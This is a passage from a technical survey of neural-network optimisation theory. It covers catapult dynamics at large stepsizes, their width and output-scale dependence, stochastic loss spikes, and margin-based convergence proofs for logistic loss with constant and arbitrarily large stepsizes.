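This example uses width 100, stepsize 1, and starting values f = 1 and λ = 3. The stepsize lies between the stability limit of 2/3 and the upper limit of 4/3. The "multiplier" column is 1 − λ + f²/100, the factor by which the next step multiplies f.

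| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Multiplier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | −1.95 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | −1.80 | 7.53 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | −1.30 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | −0.37 | 41.5 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 5.77 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 8 | −0.70 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

For three steps the output roughly doubles each time, as in ordinary divergence. The loss peaks at 83 times its starting value, but by step 7 it is lower than at the start. With a fixed kernel, the output would have reached 256 by step 8.

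At step 4 the kernel is still above 2, but the output is about to shrink because the extra term f²/100 has reached 0.83 and cancels much of the overshoot. This term vanishes as f becomes small, but that hardly matters in this run because the next step takes the kernel far below 2. The kernel eventually settles at about 0.18, so a catapult can reduce the kernel much further than stability requires.

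*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the effect with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, whose minima lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across this curve is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest, at 2, where both weights equal 1, and becomes large far out along either axis. In a run with stepsize η = 0.95 that starts where this curvature is large, the weights jump back and forth across the curve, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights eventually settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below 2/η = 2.11.

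With these two weights, gradient descent with a stepsize above 1 can never settle at a minimum, because no minimum has curvature below 2. Increasing the width removes this obstacle, because the kernel of the m-neuron network at an output of y can be as small as 2|y|/√m. For a label of 1, this is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.002 at width a million.

### Why the infinite-width theory misses the catapult

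Measure the output in units of √m by writing g = f/√m. The two equations become

g′ = (1 − ηλ + η²g²) g

λ′ = λ − ηg²(4 − ηλ)

The width now matters only through the starting value g₀ = f₀/√m, which is closer to zero in a wider network. g has to grow to order one before the kernel changes noticeably. At ηλ₀ = 3 it doubles at each step, so this takes about log₂ √m steps, or 3 at width 100, 10 at width a million and 20 at width 10¹². It takes longer closer to the stability limit. At ηλ₀ = 2.1 the output grows by only 10% per step, so a network of width a million needs about 72 steps.

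Whether the catapult appears therefore depends on the order in which one takes the limits. If the number of steps is fixed at eight as the width m goes to infinity, the kernel does not change while the output grows 256-fold. In this usual infinite-width limit, training appears to diverge at every stepsize above 2/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues instead let the number of steps grow like log m, and the catapult then occurs at any width. This does not contradict the theorems by Jacot and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, since the first covers gradient flow over a fixed time and the second covers only stepsizes below its threshold.

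The earlier argument for a frozen kernel also relies on each weight moving by only about 1/√m. At the peak of a catapult, ηf/√m is of order one, so a single step changes every weight by an amount comparable to its size, and we have no reason to expect the linearisation to hold.

One might hope to capture the catapult by adding corrections to the infinite-width theory, in powers of 1/m. In the example, the uncorrected output is (−2)ᵗ, and the first correction to the kernel works out as

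λₜ ≈ 3 − (4ᵗ − 1)/(3m)

At width 100 this gives 2.15 at step 4, close to the true 2.20. At step 5 it gives −0.41, which is impossible for a kernel value. Higher corrections contain higher powers of 4ᵗ/m, so they all become large when 4ᵗ is comparable to m, and the series blows up if it is cut off at any finite order. Lewkowycz and colleagues make the same point in terms of phase transitions. In their limit, the final kernel is exactly λ₀ for every stepsize below 2/λ₀ and changes with the stepsize above it. A Taylor series expanded below 2/λ₀ is therefore constant and cannot describe the change above it.

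After the catapult, the output is of order one again, and a wide network's kernel again stops changing. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 512 MNIST images. When they linearised the network after ten steps instead of at the start, the linearised version matched the real network's accuracy at stepsizes up to about 4/λ₀. The fixed-kernel description can therefore apply again, but with a kernel that can't be computed from the starting weights alone.

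### From the model to deep networks

With many examples and general labels, the error grows fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector and soon lies almost entirely along it. The labels become negligible because they stay of order one while the outputs grow to order √m. Lewkowycz and colleagues show that the top eigenvalue then approximately follows the same pair of equations. This result covers only linear activations, and for other networks they treated 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀ as predictions to test.

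One test trained a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on MNIST, in batches of 512. Its critical stepsize, 2/λ₀, was 6.25. Another trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, a residual image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, and its critical stepsize was 0.18. These two numbers are in different units; in the NTK parameterisation, the same Wide ResNet had a critical stepsize of 31.47. Both runs used squared loss and no momentum.

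Below the critical stepsize, the top eigenvalue stayed constant early in training and did not depend on the stepsize. Above it, the loss rose and then fell within ten steps, and the eigenvalue dropped below 2/η. In the Wide ResNet, the eigenvalue rose for a while before it dropped, which the simple model does not predict.

The model also underestimates the upper limit for ReLU networks, which kept training at stepsizes up to about 12/λ₀, three times the predicted maximum of 4/λ₀. That would be about 37 for the fully connected network and 1.1 for the Wide ResNet. A tanh network with two hidden layers stopped training near 4/λ₀, as predicted. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU may have a further way of reducing curvature, and they report the constant 12 as an empirical finding.

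### Does a catapult improve accuracy?

Researchers had often observed better test accuracy at flatter minima, so Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured that the best stepsizes would be above 2/λ₀. The results of their comparisons depend on which quantities are held equal.

With an equal number of steps, larger stepsizes gave clearly higher test accuracy. For a convolutional network trained for 437,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and a Wide ResNet trained for 12,000, the best accuracy came well above the critical stepsize and close to 12/λ₀. But Lewkowycz and colleagues point out that this comparison is biased against small stepsizes. A small stepsize leaves the weights close to where they started, so it may do worse simply because training has not got very far.

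A fairer comparison kept η times the number of steps equal across runs, which gave each run the same amount of gradient-flow time. Every run also finished at the same small stepsize, so that all had the same level of batch noise at the end. The Wide ResNet still did best above its critical stepsize. For the convolutional network, accuracy was flat up to the maximum stepsize, and the final curvature was unrelated to accuracy.

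A third test used full batches of the 512 MNIST images to remove batch noise. Each run continued until it fitted all the training labels or until η times the number of steps reached 700,000. The best accuracy again came at a stepsize close to 12/λ₀.

Large stepsizes therefore improved generalisation in some settings, but in at least one they did not. Most of these experiments used a single random start. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy curves for different stepsizes nearly coincided when plotted against η times the number of steps, which suggests that much of the practical advantage of a large stepsize is speed. The catapult is much better supported as a way to train stably than as a way to improve generalisation.

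### Proofs for other models

The first extension to ReLU replaces the network by its second-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. This keeps one more term than the linearised network, just enough for the kernel to change. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks*, analysed this expansion for a two-layer ReLU network with one training example and any label of order one. They proved that for stepsizes between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, apart from a margin at each end that vanishes with width, the loss first climbs to at least the order of

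m(ηλ₀ − 2)² / log m

and then falls back to order one. The range does not narrow as the network gets wider. This is odd at first sight, since the network itself gets closer to linear and a linear model has no such range. The explanation is that the network gets closer to linear only within a fixed distance of the start, and a catapult travels further than that.

Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, found an argument that covers many models at once by following the length of the weight vector θ. It works for models in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, such as two-layer networks with ReLU or no activation. For these, θ · ∇f = 2f. On one example with label 0, the update is θ′ = θ − ηf∇f, and squaring it gives

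‖θ′‖² = ‖θ‖² − ηf²(4 − ηλ)

This argument gives the same 4 without assuming a particular network. Suppose that the kernel satisfies λ ≤ C‖θ‖² for some constant C, and that η is below 4/(C‖θ₀‖²), where θ₀ is the starting weight vector. Then ηλ is below 4 at the first step, so the weight vector gets shorter, which keeps ηλ below 4 at the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The weights therefore cannot diverge, and in these models the loss can diverge only if the weights do.

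For the linear network, λ is exactly ‖θ‖²/m, and the argument recovers the limit 4/λ₀. For other models, the guaranteed limit is conservative because C has to cover the worst possible arrangement of the weights. In one experiment, the activation had slope 1 for positive inputs and 1/2 for negative ones. With Gaussian starting weights, the guaranteed limit is about 2.5/λ₀, but a network of width 1,024 still converged at 4.5/λ₀. For a purely quadratic model with 1,000 weights, the guaranteed limit is about 2.3/λ₀, but training converged up to 4/λ₀.

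For ReLU, the general bound shrinks to 2/λ₀ and guarantees nothing new, because half of the neurons are off at the start and add to the length of the weight vector but not to the kernel. Meltzer and Liu restore the limit of 4/λ₀ with a separate argument for ReLU with a single one-dimensional example.

They left open the range between 4/λ₀ and 12/λ₀, where ReLU networks train in practice. Their experiments with a two-layer ReLU network, trained on 128 images of the digits 0 and 1, suggest that training behaves differently there. The weight vector got shorter at stepsizes below about 4/λ₀. Above that, the weights received positive updates, and at large enough stepsizes the weight vector ended longer than it began. The network still generalised well, and more and more of its neurons were off for a typical input. Switching neurons off also lowers the kernel, so this may be the extra mechanism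 that Lewkowycz and colleagues suspected.

### Output scale instead of width

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* that the size of the catapult, which so far has seemed to depend on width, is really controlled by the scale of the network's output. They divide the output by a number γ and use a parameterisation called μP, in which the speed at which hidden neurons change does not depend on the width. A small γ produces the lazy training described earlier, while a large γ forces the weights to move far.

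For the two-layer linear network, the equations keep the same form if the stepsize is measured in units of γ², with γ² replacing 1/m. (One of the printed equations has γ where this γ² belongs.) The NTK parameterisation corresponds to γ = 1/√m, so widening a network in that parameterisation also lowers γ. The catapult comes from the decrease in γ rather than the increase in width. Atanasov and colleagues also cite work by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan that found catapults at infinite width in μP, where γ stays fixed.

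They then trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers, with γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Catapults appeared at small γ and grew larger as γ decreased, but their sweeps found none at large γ. With squared loss, catapults occurred only in a narrow band of stepsizes proportional to γ², as expected if the top of the band is a fixed multiple of the bottom.

Catapults occur over too narrow a range of stepsizes to explain how the best stepsize often scales with width. In the standard parameterisation, theory predicts that the largest stable stepsize falls like 1/m with width m, but the best stepsize in practice often falls only like 1/√m. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 cuts the stepsize 100-fold under the first rule and only 10-fold under the second. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard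 Width Scaling*, checked whether catapults could account for the difference by redoing the analysis of the two-layer linear network in the standard parameterisation. They found that the stepsize must still shrink like 1/m to avoid divergence in the first few steps. Catapults raise the largest usable stepsize by only a constant factor, about two in the linear model and six for ReLU, which doesn't change how it scales with width.

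### Repeated catapults and random batches

Lewkowycz and colleagues described a single spike in the loss near the start of training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, produced several of these spikes, or catapults, in a row. Each catapult lowers the kernel's top eigenvalue, which raises the stability limit. Increasing the stepsize past the new limit can then set off another catapult. By the end, the networks were training at stepsizes that would have made them diverge at the start.

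The same experiments show why the loss recovers so quickly. In one, a five-layer fully connected network was trained on 128 CIFAR-10 images at a stepsize of 6, above its critical stepsize of 3.6. The spike in the loss came from the part of the error along the kernel's top five eigenvectors. The error in the other directions kept falling almost steadily, so the network lost no progress there.

Zhu and colleagues saw the same two signs, a spike confined to the top eigenvectors and a fall in the kernel, when the loss spiked during stochastic gradient descent. They concluded that these spikes are also catapults. Smaller batches produced more catapults and better test results. On one synthetic dataset, cutting the batch from 2,000 examples to 5 reduced the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42 and brought the network's sensitivity to different input directions closer to the true function's. But batch size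 also changes other things, so this is weaker evidence that catapults cause the improvement than the full-batch experiments, where test performance also improved with each extra catapult.

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, supply a theory for the two-layer linear network with one random example per step. Every label is 0, and the inputs s can differ in size. A step on input s multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλs², so the growth over many steps depends on the average of

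log |1 − ηλs²|

over the examples. If the average is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If it is negative, but the factor exceeds 1 in size for some example, a spike needs a run of bad luck.

Suppose half of the examples have s² = 1 and the other half have s² = 0.5. At ηλ = 3.5, the two factors have sizes 2.5 and 0.75. Their product is above 1, so the output grows on average and will eventually spike. At ηλ = 2.5, the sizes are 1.5 and 0.25, and the output usually shrinks. Full-batch gradient descent would be stable at this stepsize, with a factor of −0.875, but SGD can still start a catapult if it draws the larger input several times in a row.

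Gess and Heydecker prove that the probability of a large spike falls only as a power of the width, and in one of their examples it is still about 0.25 at width 10¹². But a large fall in the kernel without a spike is exponentially unlikely. Similar results hold for some ReLU networks initialized so that they behave like two separate linear networks, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. In these networks, a spike can lower the kernel for one sign of input while raising it for the other.

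These results all concern squared loss and mostly small networks. Large language models also show loss spikes during pretraining, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists whether those spikes are catapults as an open problem.

### Catapults with logistic loss

The slope of the logistic loss is bounded, so corrections do not keep growing with the output as they do under squared loss. In experiments by Atanasov and colleagues, this widened the catapult range. With cross-entropy, the range ran from stepsizes of order γ² to order γ, so at γ = 0.001 the largest stepsize is about a thousand times the smallest. They derive this scaling from a one-weight model and confirm it in simulations of a two-weight model, but they do not prove that training converges throughout the range.

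Haas and colleagues also explain practical stepsizes by the choice of loss. They prove that when the stepsize falls more slowly than 1/m, but at least as fast as 1/√m, the outputs of a standard network grow without bound as the width m increases. Training then breaks down under squared loss but continues under cross-entropy, where the gradients and the hidden neurons' activations stay bounded.

A full proof of a logistic catapult exists for a very small ReLU network. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study three points on a line, −1, 0 and 1, where the outer two have label +1 and the middle one has label −1. No linear rule separates them. The network has two hidden neurons and three trainable numbers:

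f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g

For a range of starting points, they prove that a large enough constant stepsize causes a loss spike of order η, followed by an exponentially small loss within two to five updates. In a hand calculation starting from w = 1, b = 0 and g = −2 with η = 100, the loss, summed over the three points, goes from 2.75 to 425, then to 32, and then to about 10⁻¹¹.

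The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. With g = 0 instead of −2 and the same stepsize, the second update switches off both neurons on all three points. They then receive no gradient, so they stay off and the loss can't fall below log(27/4), or about 1.9. This proof doesn't use the kernel, since a network with two neurons is far from the fixed-kernel regime.

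## Constant stepsizes in classification

The convergence proof for squared loss relies on the error shrinking by a constant factor at each step. Logistic loss falls much more slowly, roughly like one over the number of steps, so the proof does not carry over to it at any stepsize. Ji and Telgarsky found a different argument for the two-layer ReLU network, which works for any constant stepsize up to 1 and requires a width that grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

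### A margin in place of the least eigenvalue

The squared-loss proofs needed the kernel's least eigenvalue λ₀ because the predictions had to reach n exact values, which required eliminating every pattern of errors. A classifier only has to get n signs right, so it is enough for the kernel's features to separate the two classes.

As before, the infinite-width feature for an input x is a function of a weight vector w, equal to x when w · x is positive and to zero otherwise. The kernel margin γ is the largest number for which some function v, whose values are vectors of length at most 1, satisfies

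E[yᵢ v(w) · xᵢ ; w · xᵢ > 0] ≥ γ for every example i

The expectation is over a standard Gaussian w and counts only the w that are active on xᵢ. One can think of v(w) as the direction in which to push a neuron that starts at w (with the sign reversed if its output weight is −1). If the neurons follow these directions and together move a distance of 1, every output moves towards its correct sign by about γ or more. A random neuron is active on a given input half the time, so γ is at most 1/2.

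Unlike λ₀, the margin γ depends on how hard the labels are to learn. For two inputs one degree apart, λ₀ is about 0.003 whatever the labels. If the labels agree, pushing every neuron in nearly the same direction helps both examples, and γ is almost 1/2. If they disagree, Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) show in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* that γ is at most half the distance between the inputs, or about 0.009.

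In *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019), Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki had already argued that separability is the more reasonable assumption for classification, and used it for smooth activations. Separability is also no stronger than the old assumption. Ji and Telgarsky's bounds imply that the margin γ is at least λ₀/n, so it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

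### The distance to a reference point

Instead of showing that the loss falls at each step, Ji and Telgarsky follow the distance from the current weights Wₜ to a fixed set of reference weights W̄. Expanding the square after one step of gradient descent gives

‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² = ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − 2η ⟨∇L(Wₜ), Wₜ − W̄⟩ + η² ‖∇L(Wₜ)‖²

where L is the averaged logistic loss. The middle term measures progress towards W̄, and the last term is the overshoot.

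For the middle term, the proof uses the fact that ReLU is homogeneous: doubling a neuron's weights doubles its output. It follows that ⟨∇fᵢ(W), W⟩ = fᵢ(W), where fᵢ is the output on example i, and so

⟨∇fᵢ(Wₜ), Wₜ − W̄⟩ = fᵢ(Wₜ) − ⟨∇fᵢ(Wₜ), W̄⟩

The last quantity is the output that the reference weights would give if each neuron were on for exactly the inputs that activate it at step t. Write Lₜ(W̄) for the loss of these outputs. Logistic loss is convex in the output, so its graph lies above its tangents, and therefore

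⟨∇L(Wₜ), Wₜ − W̄⟩ ≥ L(Wₜ) − Lₜ(W̄)

For the overshoot, let Q be the average over the examples of 1/(1 + exp(yᵢfᵢ)), which is the size of the logistic loss's slope. The gradient of each output has length at most 1, so ‖∇L‖ is at most Q. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, and it never exceeds the loss itself. Hence

‖∇L‖² ≤ Q² ≤ Q ≤ L

With η at most 1, the overshoot is then at most ηL(Wₜ), which uses up only half of the 2ηL(Wₜ) from the middle term. What remains is

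ηL(Wₜ) ≤ ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − ‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² + 2ηLₜ(W̄)

In the sum over many steps, all the distances except the first and last cancel. If the reference weights have a small loss throughout, the average training loss must also become small.

The squared-loss proofs compared the least possible progress, which contained λ₀, with the greatest possible overshoot. Here both are multiples of the current loss, so no small factor enters the stepsize. The argument works for any η below 2, not only η ≤ 1, because the progress exceeds the overshoot by η(2 − η) times the loss, which is positive. The comparison fails beyond that, and proofs for larger steps split the reference point into two parts.

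Ji and Telgarsky's result shows that the stepsize need not shrink. However, their stepsize of 1 is at most 1/8 in kernel units for this network, well below the linearised network's stability limit of 2.

### Keeping the weights near their start

The reference weights come from the margin. Neuron r moves from its starting weights wᵣ(0) by S aᵣ v(wᵣ(0))/√m, so the whole network moves a distance of at most S. (Ji and Telgarsky call this distance λ.) The proof has to show that Lₜ(W̄) is at most ε/4, where ε is the target loss, and for this it is enough that yᵢ⟨∇fᵢ(Wₜ), W̄⟩ is at least ln(4/ε) for every example. Three things contribute to that quantity:

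| Contribution | Value at least |
|---|---|
| The network's starting output | −√(2 ln(4n/δ)) |
| Starting weights of neurons that have switched on or off | −γS/2 |
| The move from the start to W̄ | 3γS/4 |

Here δ controls the probability of failure. The sum reaches ln(4/ε) if

S = (4/γ) (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))

The middle row determines the width. If no neuron has moved further than 4S/(γ√m), only about a fraction 4S/(γ√m) of the neurons can have switched for a given input. Each contributes at most 4S/(γm), so together they contribute at most 16S²/(γ²√m). This total must be below γS/4, to leave another γS/4 for the randomness of the initialization, so m must exceed 4096S²/γ⁶.

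It remains to show that no neuron moves that far. At each step a neuron moves by at most ηQ/√m, so the task is to bound the sum of ηQ over all steps. The margin helps again. Every step moves the weights along the direction from the start to W̄, and by at least (3γ/4)ηQ. But they cannot go far in that direction, because the distance inequality keeps them within √2 S of W̄ for the first 2S²/(ηε) steps. The total progress along this direction is therefore at most (1 + √2)S, and

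sum of ηQ ≤ 4(1 + √2)S/(3γ) < 4S/γ

Dividing by √m gives the distance assumed above. An argument by contradiction then closes the circle, as in the squared-loss proof.

Cao and Gu (2019) use an older method in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*. They assume a lower bound on the gradient and show that each step lowers the loss by at least a multiple of ηQ². This bounds the sum of Q², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of Q, with an extra factor of √K after K steps. They need on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring Q down to ε, so the weights may travel a distance that grows like 1/ε, whereas Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the sum of Q grows only like ln(1/ε). Cao and Gu require a width of order 1/ε² for training and 1/ε¹⁴ for their guarantee on test error. When they derive the gradient bound from a similar margin,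 their stepsize also contains a factor of γ², because they still compare the least progress with the greatest overshoot.

### The theorem in numbers

Theorem 2.2 of Ji and Telgarsky puts these pieces together. With S as above, suppose that

m ≥ 4096 S²/γ⁶ and η ≤ 1

Then with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the training loss averaged over the first

T = 2S²/(ηε) steps, rounded up,

is at most ε. At least one of those steps must then have a loss of at most ε, though not necessarily the last one.

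This example uses a margin of γ = 0.1, n = 1,000 examples, δ = 0.01, a target loss of ε = 0.01 and a stepsize of η = 1. The starting output contributes √(2 ln 400,000) ≈ 5.08 and the target loss contributes ln 400 ≈ 5.99, so S is 40 × (5.08 + 5.99) ≈ 443. The required width is 4096 × 443²/10⁻⁶, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ neurons, and training takes about 4 × 10⁷ steps. The next table changes one of these values at a time.

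| Change | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁷ |
| n = 1,000,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁷ |
| ε = 0.0001 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁹ |
| γ = 0.05 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| γ = 0.5 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁶ |

The second and third rows show why the width is called "polylogarithmic". A thousand times as many examples raise it by less than a quarter, and a target a hundred times smaller only doubles it. But a width that grows slowly can still be large, and the term doesn't cover the dependence on the margin γ, which is 1/γ⁸. Even at the largest possible margin, 1/2, the theorem requires two billion neurons.

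The guarantee for new examples is weaker still. If the margin holds for the whole data distribution, Ji and Telgarsky bound the test error by 2ε plus two terms that shrink like 1/√n, the larger of which is

16 (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ²√n)

With the values above, the bound is about 560, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only with more than 400 million examples.

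Ji and Telgarsky also cover stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step. The distance argument still works because each example's gradient obeys the same bounds, and the stepsize can again be any constant up to 1. Reaching a test error of ε takes on the order of 1/(γ²ε) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The squared-loss theorems for stochastic gradient descent needed stepsizes that shrank with n.

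### How small the margin can be

If the margin itself shrinks as the dataset grows, the width is no longer polylogarithmic in n. This happens with random labels. Let γ₁ be the margin when v only has to have average squared length at most 1, instead of length at most 1 everywhere. The looser condition means that γ is at most γ₁. Ji and Telgarsky show that γ₁² is the smallest value of

Σᵢⱼ qᵢqⱼ yᵢyⱼ K∞(xᵢ, xⱼ)

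over all weights qᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Equal weights of 1/n give an upper bound. If the labels are random signs, the terms with different i and j average to zero, and the n diagonal terms, each equal to 1/2, leave 1/(2n). The margin is therefore at most of order 1/√n.

(Ji and Telgarsky print the bound as 1/√(20n), with probability 0.9, which is too small. For n perpendicular inputs γ₁ is exactly 1/√(2n) with any labels. Markov's inequality gives √(5/n) with the same probability.)

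At a margin of order 1/√n, the factor 1/γ⁸ becomes n⁴, the same power that Song and Yang needed for squared loss. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs, γ is at most 0.022, and with the other values above, the guarantee requires a width of at least 1.3 × 10²⁰. It is reasonable that the guarantee weakens here, because no method can predict random labels on new examples.

The margin γ can be much larger when the labels have structure. If a linear rule separates the data with margin γ₀, then γ is at least γ₀/2. Ji and Telgarsky also study the noisy 2-XOR distribution. Two of its d coordinates determine the label in a way that no linear rule can reproduce, and the other coordinates are random signs. Its margin is at least 1/(60d), and it has 2ᵈ different points, so 1/γ can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. Even in this favourable case, the eighth power of a logarithm can still be enormous. With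 d = 20 and all of the roughly one million points, the guaranteed margin is 1/1,200 and the theorem requires a width of about 4 × 10³¹.

Munteanu and colleagues reduced the required width's dependence on γ from 1/γ⁸ to 1/γ² by starting the neurons in pairs, with identical weights and opposite output signs. The starting output is then exactly zero, however long the weight vectors are. A ReLU network's gradient depends only on which neurons are on, not on the length of their weights, so the starting weights can be long compared with the distance they move, and no neuron switches. This removes the first two rows of the table of contributions. In effect, the scale of the starting weights now keeps the kernel fixed, so the network needs less width. The required width is of order (log n)/γ², or about 700 neurons in the first example before constants.

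The required width must still depend on the margin. Munteanu and colleagues place n points evenly around a circle with alternating labels, which gives a margin γ of order 1/n. To fit these labels, the network's output must bend on the order of n times along a path through the points, and each ReLU neuron adds only a few bends. The width must therefore be at least of order 1/γ, whatever the training method. A proof that relies on the kernel's features separating the data at the start needs a further factor of log n in the width.

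### Deep networks

Ji and Telgarsky's treatment of the middle term fails for deep networks. If training changes all D layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2ᴰ, and ⟨∇f(W), W⟩ is D times the output instead of equal to it. Chen and colleagues don't use homogeneity, only the fact that the network is nearly linear close to initialization.

Let e be the largest error that a linear approximation makes on any training example, for any two sets of weights in the region that training explores. Replacing the true outputs by linear ones twice, once around Wₜ and once around the start, changes the progress on each example by at most 2e times the slope of the loss. Since the slope never exceeds the loss, this gives

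⟨∇L(Wₜ), Wₜ − W̄⟩ ≥ (1 − 2e) L(Wₜ) − L_lin(W̄)

where L_lin is the loss of the linearised network. The error multiplies the loss instead of adding to it, so it can stay constant while the loss goes to zero. With e = 1/8, the approximation costs a quarter of the progress. A suitable stepsize keeps the overshoot below another quarter, and the result has the same form as before:

ηL(Wₜ) ≤ ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − ‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² + 2ηL_lin(W̄)

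Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier proof for stochastic gradient descent added the approximation error e to the loss as a separate term, so e had to be as small as the target. This requires a very wide network, because e falls only like m^(−1/6), where m is the width. Reducing e from 1/8 to 0.01 would take a network almost four million times as wide.

The theorem compares the trained network with the best linearised one, whose loss ε_lin is the lowest that the linearised network can reach when each layer moves by at most R/√m. Gradient descent with a stepsize of order 1/(Dm) reaches a loss of at most 3ε_lin within about D²R²/ε_lin steps. This stepsize is constant in the NTK parameterisation when the depth D is fixed. The required width m is of order R⁸D²², up to logarithms.

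Apart from inputs of length one, the theorem itself assumes nothing about the data. The assumptions come in when one asks how large R must be, and Chen and colleagues work through several cases:

- If the gradient features at the start separate the data with margin γ, R is of order 1/γ times logarithms. The width is then polylogarithmic in n, though R⁸ brings back the factor 1/γ⁸.
- A small fraction of the examples may violate the margin. This adds at most about R times that fraction to ε_lin, so the fraction has to be comparable to the target loss.
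- If one assumes only that inputs with different labels are at least a fixed distance apart, R grows like n^(3/2) and the width like n¹². This case includes random labels, and the bound on test error becomes useless.

The required width also grows quickly with depth, since D²² is already about 2 × 10¹⁵ at D = 5. Chen and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, using between 100 and 10,000 images, and looked for the smallest width that fitted all the labels. This width grew roughly like a power of log n. That agrees with the theorem, but over such a range a power of log n is hard to tell from a small power of n, and the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires.

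*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) improved the test guarantee for deep networks with smooth activations. Under the same kind of margin, its bound on the test loss falls like 1/(γ²n) at fixed depth and does not grow with the width, whereas Chen and colleagues' bound for networks of modest width falls like √(m/n)/γ². The guarantee also applies to the final weights, not just to the best step. The required width is still polylogarithmic in n at fixed depth, but the power of (log n)/γ increases with every layer. Taheri and colleagues return to the descent lemma's condition on the stepsize, which makes the loss fall at every step.

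## Arbitrarily large stepsizes in classification

Ji and Telgarsky's distance argument works only up to a stepsize of 2, where the overshoot can outweigh the progress towards the reference weights. In their 2024 paper on logistic loss, Wu and colleagues removed this limit by placing the reference weights further away as the stepsize grows. Their proof covers any stepsize for linear classifiers and sufficiently wide two-layer networks. At large stepsizes the loss may rise and fall for a while (the oscillating phase), but it eventually drops below a threshold and only falls after that (the stable phase).

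### Splitting the reference point

The main idea already appears with a linear classifier f(x) = w · x, trained by gradient descent from w₀ = 0 on the averaged logistic loss L. Inputs have length at most 1, and some unit vector w* separates the classes with margin γ, meaning yᵢ xᵢ · w* ≥ γ for every example. This margin is measured in input space, and the kernel margin will replace it for networks. The curvature of L is at most 1/4, so the descent lemma guarantees that the loss decreases for stepsizes below 8.

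As in the previous section, let Q be the average size of the logistic slope over the examples, and follow the squared distance from wₜ to a reference point w̄. The overshoot term, η² ‖∇L(wₜ)‖², is what limited the stepsize there. Wu and colleagues write w̄ = w̄₁ + w̄₂ and group the overshoot with w̄₂, so that one step changes the squared distance by

2η ⟨∇L(wₜ), w̄₁ − wₜ⟩ + η ( 2⟨∇L(wₜ), w̄₂⟩ + η ‖∇L(wₜ)‖² )

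We now choose w̄₂ = (η/2γ) w*. Every example moves the weights along w* by at least γ times its slope, so ⟨∇L, w*⟩ is at most −γQ and 2⟨∇L, w̄₂⟩ is at most −ηQ. As before, ‖∇L‖² is at most Q, so the large bracket is never positive for any stepsize. A larger η makes the overshoot worse, but it also moves the reference point proportionally farther away, and the progress towards that point always at least offsets the overshoot.

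What remains involves only w̄₁. By convexity,

‖wₜ₊₁ − w̄‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w̄‖² + 2η (L(w̄₁) − L(wₜ))

Summing over t steps cancels the intermediate distances. With w̄₁ = (ln(γ²ηt)/γ) w*, the reference loss L(w̄₁) is at most 1/(γ²ηt), and the loss averaged over the first t steps is at most

(1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²/4) / (γ²ηt)

For a fixed stepsize, this bound falls like ln²(t)/t, however large η is. At a fixed t, it grows in proportion to η once η is large, so it does not yet show a benefit from large steps. The same inequality bounds the length of wₜ by order η/γ, up to a logarithmic factor.

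### When the loss starts to fall steadily

The second derivative of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself, so the curvature of L at w is at most L(w). Low loss therefore means flat ground, where a large step is safe. To make this precise, Wu and colleagues apply the descent lemma to ln L, whose curvature is at most 1 everywhere:

ln L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ ln L(wₜ) − η (1/L(wₜ) − η/2) ‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

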